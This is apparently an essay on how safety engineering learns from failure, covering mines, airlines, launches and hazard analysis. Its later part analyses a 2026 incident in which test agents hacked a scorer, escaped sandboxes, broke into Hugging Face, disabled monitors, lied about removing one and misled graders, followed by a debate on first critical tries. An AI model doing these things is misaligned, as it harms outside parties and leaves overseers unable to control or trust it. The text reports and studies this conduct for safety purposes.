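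The share of new failures also depends on how investigators classify accidents with several causes. In 1997 a Southwest Airlines jet sucked birds into an engine, and the pilot abandoned the take-off improperly. A flight attendant then ordered an evacuation without telling the captain, consulting the other attendants or finding out where the suspected fire was. There was no fire, but one passenger was seriously injured. The airline had not trained all its crew members to work together. Haunschild and Sullivan (2002) count six causes in *Learning from Complexity*. A survey that allowed only one cause per accident could classify this one under birds, pilot error, cabin crew or training.

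The same difficulty arises when a survey separates new dangers from neglected ones. Suppose in 60 of 100 accidents somebody broke a well-known rule, in 10 nobody could have known of the danger, and in 30 an ordinary mistake set off a mechanism that nobody understood. An investigator who looks for broken rules and ordinary mistakes will blame 90 accidents on neglect, while one who looks for new mechanisms will find them in 40. The Aloha accident belongs in the group of 30, since federal investigators blamed poor maintenance and Downer blamed a false belief about cracks.

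Researchers can seldom check such decisions. *A manifesto for Reality-based Safety Science* (Rae, Provan and Aboelssaad, 2020) complains that accident data almost always reach researchers after investigators have filtered and interpreted them. An insurer or a court wants to know who should pay, so its investigators have more reason to look for a broken rule than for a gap in engineering theory. The surveys support the view that most structural failures involve knowledge that engineers already had, but they therefore cannot give a reliable percentage.

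### Coal mines after a death

Madsen (2009), in *These Lives Will Not Be Lost in Vain*, studied fatal accidents in American coal mines from 1983 to 2006 and concluded that mines learned from their own disasters and those at other mines. His university, BYU, reports that the data covered 938 fatal accidents and 20,864 mines. After a fatal accident, the risk of another at the same mine was about 85 per cent lower for two years. The effect then faded, and the risk was back to normal about five years after the accident. A minor accident reduced the risk of a fatal one by 7 per cent, but only for a year.

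The 85 per cent figure is uncertain because fatal accidents are rare at any one mine. Madsen said that a given mine has one about every 250 years. At that rate, in the two years after each of the 938 accidents, the mines involved would have had only seven or eight more in total if nobody had learned anything. A reduction of 85 per cent would leave about one. Mines that have had a fatal accident are probably more dangerous than average, so the real numbers may be larger, but the estimate still depends on a small difference in the number of accidents.

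Madsen also found that a fatal accident lowered the risk of another at any American mine by about 2.5 to 3 per cent. The country averaged 39 fatal accidents a year, so this reduction would prevent about one for each year it lasted. At the mine that had the accident, an 85 per cent lower risk for two years would prevent less than a hundredth of an accident, assuming the mine had an average accident rate. If Madsen's estimates are right, almost all the benefit of learning from a fatal accident goes to people who work at other mines, even if the original mine was ten times as dangerous as average.

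*Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining* (Gowrisankaran, He and colleagues, 2015), a later study, only partly supports Madsen's result. It followed underground coal mines quarter by quarter from 2000 to 2014. After a death at a mine, its less severe accidents fell by 14 per cent, but accidents that killed or permanently disabled someone did not change significantly. Such accidents are so rare that the study could have missed a real improvement, but it did not confirm the large effect Madsen found.

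The economists found a much stronger response to disasters. They defined these as accidents with at least five deaths. In the second year after a disaster, the death rate at other mines in the same state was 83 per cent below average, and the rate of less severe accidents was 17 per cent below. The number of managers in the state's coal industry rose by 41 per cent, while productivity fell by 11 per cent. They found no sign that inspectors had become stricter at these other mines.

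The fall in productivity suggests that the mines applied old knowledge rather than discovering something new. In the economists' model, a mine divides its workers between digging coal and keeping the mine safe. A disaster nearby makes managers expect the next accident to be more expensive, so they put more work into safety and get less coal. If miners had discovered a better method, they might have become safer without losing output. The evidence is not conclusive, because a disaster could also reveal that a fast method was dangerous, and abandoning that method would lower output too. But Madsen similarly thinks that a death reminds people to follow safety procedures they already have.

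This would also explain why the improvement fades so quickly. Madsen points out that 37 per cent of mining employees leave their jobs each year. If every worker is equally likely to leave, only about 10 per cent of those present at an accident will still work at the mine five years later. The written procedures remain, so people probably pay less attention to them over time. Five years is much less than the thirty that Sibly and Walker thought bridge engineers might take to forget the limits of a design.

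### Airlines and railroads

Haunschild and Sullivan studied 1,346 accidents and incidents at 310 American airlines between 1983 and 1997. An incident is an event that affects or could affect safety without causing serious injury or substantial damage. They asked whether airlines learned more when their accidents and incidents had varied causes. They sorted the causes into 23 categories and measured variety with the formula −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of causes in category i. An accident with a single cause scores 0. One with two mechanical faults and one pilot error scores 0.64, and one with a mechanical fault, a pilot error and a maintenance error scores 1.10.

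The average airline in the analysis had 4.07 accidents and incidents per 100,000 departures. Airlines whose recent events had more varied causes had fewer events later. An increase of one standard deviation in the variety of causes went with 1.66 fewer events per 100,000 departures, while the same increase in the number of recent events went with only about 0.2 fewer. This suggests that airlines learn little from one more accident of a familiar kind. But airlines with more events also tended to have more varied ones, which makes the two effects hard to separate.

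An airline executive gave Haunschild and Sullivan an example of how having different kinds of accidents can help a company learn. Within a year, one of the airline's pilots took off without removing ice from the aircraft, and its mechanics forgot to replace covers on two engines, which then lost their oil in flight. The accidents seemed unrelated, but when managers compared them, they found that both the pilot and the mechanics had been hurrying to keep flights on time. If both accidents had involved ice, the managers might simply have blamed the pilots. The managers learned how their own company worked, while the dangers of ice and missing engine covers were already known to its pilots and mechanics.

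The airline data also suggest that lessons fade. Haunschild and Sullivan tried several ways of counting past events, and the one that fit best counted only the previous three years, with full weight for the latest year, two-thirds for the year before and one-third for the year before that. The methods differed little in fit, however, so this is weaker evidence of forgetting than Madsen's five-year pattern.

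Whether airlines learned from one another is less clear. Those that flew many types of aircraft had fewer accidents and incidents as the industry gained experience, while those with few types did not. But Haunschild and Sullivan measured the industry's experience by the total miles all airlines had flown. That total grew every year while technology improved and regulations changed, so the result cannot show that airlines learned specifically from other airlines' failures.

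The evidence from railroads is more direct. Baum and Dahlin (2007) analysed the accident costs of large American freight railroads from 1975 to 2001 in *Aspiration Performance and Railroads’ Patterns of Learning from Train Wrecks and Crashes*. Railroads benefited more from their own operations and accidents when their accident rates were near the levels they aspired to, and more from those of other railroads when their rates moved away from those levels. Dahlin and Baum's *My Accident or Yours?* describes four ways to learn from failure. A railroad can analyse its own accidents. Without having an accident itself, it can also copy how others responded to theirs, adopt what outside investigators recommend after a particular accident, or follow rules that regulators base on patterns across many accidents.

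### Rocket launches and a statistical trap

Spaceflight provides the most direct test of Petroski's claim that failure teaches more than success, because it is usually obvious whether a launch succeeded. *Failing to Learn?* (Madsen and Desai, 2010) compared experience of failure with experience of success. According to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*, the study reviewed more than 4,600 orbital launches by nine countries from 1957 to 2004, of which 426 failed. Organisations that had suffered failures were less likely to fail later than those with no failures on record.

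Madsen and Desai also estimated that, after a year, organisations kept 89 per cent of what they had learned from failures but only 34 per cent of what they had learned from successes. If knowledge fades at a steady rate, organisations lose half of what they learn from failures in about six years, and half of what they learn from successes in less than eight months.

They also found that organisations learned little from near misses. In 2002 the space shuttle *Atlantis* lost a piece of insulating foam during launch, but the mission succeeded and NASA investigated very little. The next year *Columbia* also lost foam during launch, and the shuttle was destroyed and its crew of seven died. This time investigators went through 30,000 documents, conducted more than 200 interviews and recommended 29 changes.

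The comparison between success and failure is less reliable. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* shows that a common statistical method can produce evidence of learning even when nobody has learned anything. The method predicts the result of each attempt from the numbers of earlier successes and failures.

| Launch | Earlier successes | Earlier failures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Success |
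| 2 | 1 | 0 | Success |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | Failure |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | Success |
| 5 | 3 | 1 | Success |
| 6 | 4 | 1 | Failure |

One of the first three launches fails, and so does one of the last three, so the company has not improved. But the count of earlier failures goes up right after each failure, so among launches with the same count, the one that fails always has the most earlier successes. A standard linear regression on this table estimates that each earlier success raises the chance of failure by 50 percentage points and that each earlier failure lowers it by 100. A researcher who believed this would conclude that the company learns from failure and grows careless with success.

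The researchers then simulated 1,000 records of 1,000 random attempts, with a 1 per cent chance of failure each time. Most records showed statistically significant evidence of learning, although no learning had taken place. This is partly because running totals drift over time, and ordinary significance tests do not allow for this.

The same method, applied to real liver transplants, again showed apparent learning from deaths, but the effect was only about half as large as in random data. At American transplant centres between 1989 and 2011, there was no sign of learning from the previous operation alone. If the previous patient had died within a day of the operation, the next patient's risk of dying within a day was about 1.8 per cent, compared with an average of about 1.1 per cent.

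The critics list the studies of launches, railroads and airlines among those that used similar methods, but don't claim to have refuted those studies. The criticism applies most strongly to the launch study, because it used running totals of successes and failures. Haunschild and Sullivan counted events over only three years, which is close to what the critics recommend, and their main finding concerns variety rather than totals.

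The launch counts raise further doubts. *51 Years of Space Launches and Failures* lists 419 failures, fewer than Madsen and Desai found in a shorter period, so researchers disagree even about which launches failed. More than 5 per cent of orbital launches still failed in 2024, and the rate had not improved significantly in fifty years. Individual organisations may have learned while newcomers with new rockets kept the overall rate up. But the evidence that failure teaches more than success is too weak to support much of Petroski's strong claim.

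### What a falling accident rate leaves open

In commercial aviation, by contrast, safety clearly improved. Haunschild and Sullivan reproduce figures showing that American Airlines had 24.8 accidents per million departures in 1957–60 and 3.8 in 1981–86. This fall doesn't show where the knowledge came from. Investigators learned from crashes during those years, but designers could also have removed dangers through calculation and testing, and airlines could have bought better equipment or trained pilots better.

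Researchers who isolate the effect of accidents can estimate how much safer a mine became after a death, but not how many deaths its designers had already prevented, because accident databases don't record prevented deaths. A mine could also become much safer after a death without anyone learning anything new, as the fall in mining productivity suggests. To find out where safety knowledge came from, researchers would have to trace individual safety measures back to the crashes, tests or calculations that led to them.

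### How well hazard analysis predicts accidents

Much of safety engineering depends on analysis done in advance, so the accuracy of that analysis matters as much as what people learn from accidents. Rae and colleagues argue that researchers have hardly measured whether the methods for this analysis work. One example is the safety case, a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Companies and regulators rely on safety cases or their equivalents in aviation, shipping, rail, oil and gas, and nuclear power. According to Rae and colleagues, little or no research has tested whether safety cases make systems safer. They note that a 2016 review, written partly by pioneers of the method, still called for research on its effectiveness.

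Rae and colleagues make the same complaint about methods for explaining accidents. Leveson introduced a model in 2004 that treats an accident as a problem of the whole system, and other researchers developed rival models. Many papers apply these models, but Rae and colleagues know of no case in which two of them made different, testable predictions. Their paper is a manifesto, and they acknowledge that it contains personal opinions. Even if they exaggerate, engineers have little evidence to guide them in choosing one method of hazard analysis over another.

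The share of accidents that somebody foresaw depends on whether people act on warnings as well as on how good the warnings are. Suppose a plant has 40 serious hazards. Its engineers find and fix 36 of them, and the four they missed later cause accidents. A researcher who studies those accidents will conclude that the engineers predicted none of them, although they found 90 per cent of the hazards. If the managers had ignored the engineers' findings, most of the accidents would have come from hazards on the list, and the analysis would have looked far more accurate.

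The surveys of structural failures have the same problem. The failures that remain will mostly be surprises if engineers act on nearly everything they know, but most will look like neglect if engineers often ignore what they know. Matousek and Schneider's conclusion that checking could have prevented many failures is good evidence that people did not use existing knowledge well, but it doesn't show how much of that knowledge came from theory and how much from earlier collapses.

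Estimates of probability are even harder to test than lists of hazards, because the accidents are rare. WASH-1400 estimated one meltdown in 20,000 reactor-years. That implies about a 2.5 per cent chance of a meltdown in the first 500 reactor-years, roughly the total that nuclear plants had accumulated by the time of Three Mile Island. The estimate was probably too low, but one accident is too little evidence to tell by how much.

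Incidents offer a better test than accidents because there are more of them. Between 1986 and 1996 the nine largest American airlines had an average of 3.1 accidents and 18 serious incidents per year. If analysts predicted which parts or procedures would cause trouble, and how often, researchers could check the predictions against nearly six times as many events. They would also have to record which hazards engineers had fixed in the meantime and how many predicted problems never appeared. The results would apply to accidents only to the extent that accidents and incidents have the same causes.

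## The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by AI agents

AI developers also had serious incidents in 2026, and investigators documented one well enough to ask the four questions about it. In July OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, was testing how well its newest models could break into computer systems. The models ran as agents, programs that work through a task step by step without a person directing them. OpenAI meant each agent to attack a practice target from inside a sandbox, an isolated computer with no general access to the internet. Some agents got out and broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that they also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name.

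According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI's own security alerts did not go off until 19 July, and its staff connected them to the attack the next day. The incident was a small accident for Hugging Face but a near miss for people who worry about losing control of AI systems, and OpenAI called it a "warning shot".

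OpenAI let three outside researchers examine what the agents had done. Two came from METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and one from Redwood Research, which studies how to control them. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised channel, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The 1,200 were a small share of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI had launched. The vast majority of the agents using the channel at the height of the attack took part in it, so the other 500 did not all refuse to join.

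These figures are estimates. The researchers spent six days at OpenAI, which set the dates they could study and could remove non-public information from their report. They also left much of the reading to AI tools that they describe as often unreliable.

### What researchers had predicted in 2016

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) listed five ways in which AI systems might cause accidents. One was reward hacking, in which a system finds an easy way to score well that defeats the purpose of the task. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess might switch off its own camera or cover the mess with something opaque. Another was negative side effects, such as the robot knocking over a vase because it can clean faster that way.

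The July tests gave agents a strong reason to cheat. To pass, an agent had to exploit a flaw in a program and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. Some of the tasks had no solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22 per cent), but these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident.

Within hours, the agents found a way to produce the right flag without exploiting anything. OpenAI's scorer, the program that decided whether they passed, would have accepted it. But agents had read a published description of the test and inferred that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. They spent the following days looking for ways to fool this check, which did not exist. METR concluded that the attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort, and that the agents' main aim was to find out how the scorer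 worked.

OpenAI's account gives more weight to agents looking for solutions online. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher on the team, writes in his own summary that learning about the scorer was the most common reason in the agents' written reasoning, though some were looking for solutions or passwords. Amodei and colleagues had named this kind of accident ten years earlier. Either aim is reward hacking as they defined it, and the harm to Hugging Face was a negative side effect, like the vase that the robot in their example knocks over while doing its task.

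### What the definition of reward hacking left open

A developer can know that a system may exploit its scoring without knowing how far it will go. Amodei and colleagues wrote that an agent might need to be "quite sophisticated" to hack its reward in a dangerous way, and they expected the problem to matter more as systems became more capable. They were right, but their warning was as general as the one about small leaks in the Reactor Safety Study, and it gave OpenAI no particular reason to protect another company from a test.

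The definition also concerns a single system and its score, while the agents in July worked as a group. They divided the work, and some risked failing their own task to get information for the others. OpenAI thinks this habit began in training, where it let some agents cooperate on a shared task, and carried over to agents with separate tasks. Agents also took up one another's goals. One noted that attacking Hugging Face was unauthorised, but went ahead after another agent told it to. Others recognised that the attack was wrong and left.

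The attack could not have improved anyone's score, which may be its least expected feature. A designer who looked for every way to raise a score in this test would have found the shortcut to the flag, but would have had no reason to look further. To predict the break-in, the designer would also have had to guess what the agents would wrongly infer about the scorer.

### The warnings in May

OpenAI had a more specific warning from its own training runs. In late May one of its teams saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and agents reaching the internet when they should not have been able to. On 4 July heavy activity by agents brought down an internal service. Security staff repaired it, and the tests resumed. The leaders of that response did not know how much the agents had been communicating. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several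 such signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

This closely resembles Davis-Besse, because the same behaviour had already appeared in a less dangerous setting and only part of the company knew. But Bert Dunn's memo explained what would happen in a reactor at full power, whereas OpenAI says its staff had not yet understood what the agents' behaviour implied. By the test for a foresight failure, the warning came early enough, but it described the mechanism only partly and did not reach everyone who needed it.

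OpenAI also already had part of the remedy in automated monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the text in which the model reasons before it acts. The monitors covered many of its training runs and most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not these tests. OpenAI says the monitoring system it was running in late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. It had studied the incident by then, so the July version might have done worse. OpenAI also found that the instructions and controls in its public products could make agents over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during this test.

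The answers to the four questions therefore resemble those for the reactors more than those for the Comet. Researchers had named the hazard in 2016, and OpenAI's staff had seen an early form of it in May. They understood reward hacking but not how agents would cooperate to do it. They had a partial remedy, which OpenAI applied more widely because of the break-in.

### Pauses, monitoring and safety cases

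After the break-in, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned runs on hold for longer. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training strengthens whatever behavior earned a high score, including cheating. OpenAI found that complex cheating had become more common during one of the runs that produced the main model in the attack.

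OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model of this level uses tools in training or testing. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company is also training models to stop or ask for help when a task is impossible, and to distrust instructions from other agents.

On 28 September OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on one of the most capable ("frontier") models. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI called that "an aspirational north star" and doubted that it could yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists some of the proposal's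 contents, including records that agents cannot alter and a system that automatically pauses a run after a serious alert. The proposal does not cover models in use.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that by 18 November the company had introduced safety cases and trained frontier models without live internet access. These are substantial changes to make in four months, although Rae and colleagues' complaint that safety cases are largely untested applies to OpenAI's too.

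The break-in also led Anthropic to look for incidents it had missed. In *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence*, a commentary on regulation, Brinsa (2026) recounts that the company reviewed its records after a competitor's disclosure. In late July it found that three of its Claude models had got into the real systems of three organisations during tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but the test machines were misconfigured and had access. The earliest cases dated from April. If Anthropic had found and published them then, OpenAI would have had a warning before its own tests in July.

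Airlines share such information through reporting schemes, but AI developers mostly decide what to disclose. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief of September 2026, notes that California officials judged the Hugging Face incident too minor for the state's mandatory reporting rule. The European Union's rules do not require an independent investigation. GovAI recommends that governments require reports of near misses and independent investigations of serious ones. In October three American agencies published ten practices for handling incidents during training and testing, but ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes them as voluntary.

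### What happened again

On 20 September, about ten weeks after the break-in, an OpenAI research model in training used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. Monitoring raised the alarm within 15 minutes, but Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours. Kahn writes in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026) that the improvements OpenAI had made since July were not enough. In the mining studies, lessons faded over years, so forgetting is unlikely to explain a failure after ten weeks.

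OpenAI paused training again, this time for 11 days, and set teams of agents to attack its defences. The agents escaped from sandboxes and reached the internet through flaws the company had not known about. OpenAI repaired these and resumed training on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reproduces a statement in which OpenAI said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which is a narrower claim than saying that no route exists. METR and Redwood separately reported weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed those that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

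Within a week of the restart, agents interfered with the monitoring. On 3 October, an agent working on OpenAI's own software switched off alerts meant for the security team. It had been instructed not to send messages on the workplace chat system and apparently applied that instruction to the alerts. On 6 October, another agent removed its monitor while copying code, then told the programmer that it had not. OpenAI did not know whether the agents had followed their instructions too eagerly or tended to avoid monitoring, and said it had no "satisfying explanation" (The Korea Times, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors*, 2026).

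Two more cases appeared in November. Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Model Wrote Its Own Network Code to Get Around Sandbox Restrictions*, describes one research model that tried to get round limits on its network access and another that tried to mislead the AI systems grading its work. Misleading a grader is almost the same as the cleaning robot covering up a mess.

### Lessons that AI developers have not taken up

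Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* that people knew the hazards behind Chernobyl, Three Mile Island, Fukushima and Bhopal beforehand but did not act on them, for social, political and economic reasons. They see the same conditions in AI companies, including constant rush, reluctance to pass on bad news, and rewards for performance over safety. Their explanation does not depend on anything new about AI. The paper came out in July, but they wrote it before the break-in became public.

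The paper claims too much about past disasters. It also cites Perrow's view that designers would have removed a failure if they had foreseen it, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the hazards were well known. But its diagnosis fits much of what happened at OpenAI, where one team's observations in May did not reach the people who needed them and the monitors did not cover the most dangerous tests. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, later resigned and blamed culture more than missing rules in an essay that thezvi quotes in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*.

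Kroll and colleagues also criticise developers for treating safety as a property of individual parts. They recall that Boeing argued a system on the 737 MAX was safe because it had worked on a military tanker, although the two versions differed in important ways. OpenAI had likewise tested its sandbox and considered it sound, but agents later combined several unknown flaws to escape.

Their account is less convincing where they reject the idea of risk "from AI" and say that AI systems are not so novel. A better-run company would probably have caught the agents sooner, but it would still have had to explain why they attacked another company's computers. The agents also searched for ways around their safeguards, a problem that managers at Three Mile Island did not face with their equipment.

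### Learning or patching

On an optimistic reading, the field is learning from failures it can survive. In July, agents communicated for 11 days before OpenAI's security alerts exposed them, while in September monitoring took 15 minutes to detect a model. The September model gained only limited access, and OpenAI then searched for flaws before anyone exploited them. This resembles Morone and Woodhouse's strategy of tightening precautions when a danger proves worse than expected.

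The other interpretation is that OpenAI is fixing individual weaknesses while models find new ones. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to ask whether a developer's planned fixes would reliably address the root causes. OpenAI warns that future incidents may not resemble this one. Engineers who changed the relief valve settings on one make of reactor could expect the next reactor of that make to behave the same way, but a fix for one AI model may not work on its successor, which may have untested abilities.

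In *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (2026), Long, a doctoral student in safety assurance at the University of York, argues that safety cases run into unsolved scientific questions when engineers apply them to advanced AI. To make a safety case, an engineer first draws a boundary around the system and states the conditions in which it will operate. If the boundary is too narrow, the argument overlooks real risks, and if it is too wide, the engineer has to answer for things outside anyone's control. This boundary would have been hard to draw for the July tests. A safety case that covered only the sandbox would have left out Hugging Face, which the agents attacked, but one that covered everything an escaped agent could reach would have had to include much of the internet.

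The number of reported incidents cannot show which of the two readings is correct. OpenAI has been reviewing past activity since July and has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions by its agents. Suppose agents misbehaved 100 times in one month and monitors caught 10 cases, then in a later month they misbehaved 50 times and monitors caught 40. Reports would quadruple even though misbehaviour had halved. To tell whether safety had improved, outsiders would need to know how many tasks the agents attempted and what share of misbehaviour the monitors caught.

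The evidence so far supports optimism about detecting escapes but pessimism about the models' behaviour. OpenAI notices escapes much faster than it did in July, but it relies on monitors to do so, and in October it could not explain why its agents had disabled them. One of the METR investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the break-in a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

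## Whether alignment can mature if its worst failure cannot be survived

The July break-in did little lasting damage, so OpenAI could investigate it and change how it tested its models. Some researchers fear that a failure of a far more capable system would leave nobody alive to investigate it. In that case, alignment could not mature the way steamboat and airliner safety did, because researchers would have to prevent the worst accident the first time it became possible.

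In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) defined an existential risk as one that could wipe out intelligent life from Earth or permanently and drastically limit its potential. He argued that people cannot manage such risks by waiting to see what happens, limiting the damage and learning from it. They have to foresee the danger and pay for prevention before anything goes wrong. In one of his examples, the makers of a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, give it the wrong goal. They ask it to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns the whole solar system into a computer, killing the person who asked.

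Bostrom also gave reasons to expect people to do this badly. Nobody has seen such a disaster, so people may not take it seriously enough. Everyone benefits when somebody reduces the risk, so each country or company is tempted to leave the expense to others. People may also foresee a danger and still fail to prevent it, as they did with the nuclear arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union.

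### The argument for a critical try

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on AI alignment, applied this reasoning to AI in a list of dangers that he published in 2022. Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, defends it at length. ("ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence.) The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. If an AI system is powerful enough to kill everyone and turns against people, nobody will be left to correct the mistake.
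2. Developers can therefore experiment safely only on systems too weak to do this.
3. Powerful systems will differ from weak ones in ways that affect safety.
4. So a method of alignment that developers worked out on weak systems has to succeed on the first powerful one, where nobody has tested it.

Yudkowsky calls that first use of a powerful system the "first critical try", meaning the first attempt whose failure would prevent any further attempt. Häfele had a similar worry about reactors, but even a terrible reactor accident would have left some engineers alive to study it.

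The argument depends mostly on the third premise. One of Yudkowsky's reasons for it is that a weak system that reasons well will know it can't win a fight with its developers, and may behave well for that reason alone. He compares testing such a system to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether to trust them with a billion, since a thief would return the ten dollars too. He also argued in 2022 that some problems would first appear only in powerful systems, and that others would come back after developers had apparently fixed them.

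Yudkowsky accepts that people can learn from weaker systems but denies that they will learn enough. He also rejects trying to work everything out by pure theory, and says that mathematics could never prove an AI safe. He does not demand the guarantee of harmlessness that Wildavsky attacked, and said in 2022 that he would settle for a powerful, useful system with a less than even chance of killing a billion people.

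### Viking 1, Mars Observer and the Maginot Line

Yudkowsky supports his argument with two space missions and a war. NASA's engineers designed the Viking 1 lander to accept new software by radio, since nobody could go to Mars to repair it. In November 1982, after the lander had worked on Mars for six years, they sent an update to make better use of its ageing battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The lander could no longer receive instructions, and NASA never regained contact.

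The Viking example is meant to show that being able to correct mistakes does not protect a system from all of them, because some mistakes destroy the means of correction. Developers who plan to retrain a misbehaving AI, or switch it off, depend on the AI not having interfered with those controls. OpenAI had a small case of such interference in October, when an agent switched off alerts meant for the security team. But the Viking error was an ordinary one that engineers could in principle have caught by loading the update onto a copy of the lander's computer on Earth. So although Viking is good evidence that losing the means of correction is fatal, it is weak evidence that engineers could not have foreseen the loss.

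NASA launched Mars Observer, an $813 million probe, in September 1992 and lost contact with it 330 days later, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours had leaked past a valve and collected in the pipes during the flight, then exploded when the engine restarted. NASA understood the physics and chemistry, had flown earlier probes and could test equipment in vacuum chambers, but it could not reproduce eleven months of weightlessness on the ground, just as Boeing could not reproduce nineteen years of salt air in its laboratory.

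Yudkowsky argues that careful people with sound theory still failed because of a fairly small difference between testing and use. He expects the difference between a weak AI and a superintelligence to be much larger, and he thinks developers understand their models far less well than NASA understood leaking vapour. He compares these developers to alchemists, who had many recipes that worked but could not explain why.

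France began building the Maginot Line, a chain of forts along its borders, in 1929. Its generals had studied the First World War and designed forts that would have worked well in that war. They left a gap at the Ardennes forest because they expected an army to take at least three days, and probably a week, to get through, which would give French troops time to arrive. In May 1940 the German army crossed faster than that, and France fell.

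This example counters several reasons for optimism. The generals had learned from experience, but some of their lessons were wrong. The invasion was gradual, with one battalion following another, but still too fast for anyone to rebuild the forts. French soldiers fought many battles, but France had only one chance at the war as a whole. Yudkowsky makes the same point about a shoe company, which can redesign a shoe many times but usually closes once it runs out of money.

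The fall of France was also partly a failure of foresight. Yudkowsky mentions that French commanders had ignored war games suggesting that Germany might come through the Ardennes. Germany also had only one chance, and its plan worked. Having only one chance makes failure worse, but not necessarily more likely.

Yudkowsky chose three failures, so his examples cannot show how often first attempts fail. The Viking landers themselves reached Mars and worked for years without anyone touching them. The examples do show that theory, testing and earlier experience can all be good and still not prevent failure.

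### Learning from weaker systems

The best-known reply to Yudkowsky's 2022 list is *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2022). Christiano accepted that developers must get alignment right on the first critical try, but he accused Yudkowsky of often confusing this with the claim that nobody can learn anything about alignment from earlier experiments and failures. He expected researchers to learn a great deal by building small models of alignment failures, studying what happens inside existing systems, and working on open theoretical questions.

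Yudkowsky had argued that an AI might pretend to be aligned, and that about half of all alignment problems might appear only after this pretence had begun to hide them. Christiano replied that researchers can study such pretence in advance. In his view, if they fail to solve it, the hidden problems make no difference, because the deceptive AI will already have won. If they solve it, they can see the other problems and work on them. His reasoning is sound, but it depends on a solution to deception that still works on a system much better at deceiving than those they studied.

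Christiano also denied that developers will face one enormous jump. They train systems continuously as abilities rise, so each new system should differ only a little from the last. But bridge engineers advanced in modest steps too, and the Tacoma Narrows Bridge still collapsed. Small steps give people more chances to notice trouble, but the engineers who saw other new bridges undulate in 1939 could not agree on the cause in time.

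Engineers usually have to solve a problem before their product will work. Christiano thought companies could probably build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so nothing would force them to solve it until it was too late. He thought this made the problem much harder for institutions to handle, but not much harder scientifically. Steamboat owners were in a similar position, since most trips made money and ended without an explosion.

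The researcher Sam Marks commented on Christiano's post that Yudkowsky's framing downplayed trial and error on non-critical attempts. He thought AI systems might try to deceive people before they were good at it, which would give researchers some chances to learn. He also thought some products would not sell until companies had solved part of the alignment problem. For example, nobody could use an AI to run a power grid if it kept doing unsafe things.

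Marks restated his view in 2026 in the discussion of Yudkowsky's post. He wrote that there is some probability of an irreversible catastrophe at each level of AI ability, and that preparation using weaker systems can lower it substantially. This preparation includes alignment research, stronger defences in the outside world, and getting useful work out of the weaker systems. How much it helps depends on how long people have with those systems, how well they use the time, and how closely the weaker systems resemble the stronger ones.

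Yudkowsky's defenders in that discussion replied that the question had always been whether people would learn enough. An opposing commenter agreed that the disagreement was about how much people would learn, but said the post contained nothing that would settle it.

Both sides can be right about learning and still disagree about survival. Suppose a powerful system has 20 independent problems, each of which would be fatal, and that work on weaker systems gives researchers a 95 per cent chance of solving each one. They will probably learn enough to solve at least 18, but the chance of solving all 20 is 0.95²⁰, or only 36 per cent. With a 99 per cent chance for each problem, it rises to 82 per cent. It would be higher if one method solved many of the problems together, and lower if there were more problems than anybody had thought of.

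### Whether there will be one critical try

In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) points out that drinking from a new bottle of water is a critical try, because the drinker could not learn from a fatal poisoning. People don't worry about it because poison is so unlikely, and a critical try is frightening only if failure is reasonably likely.

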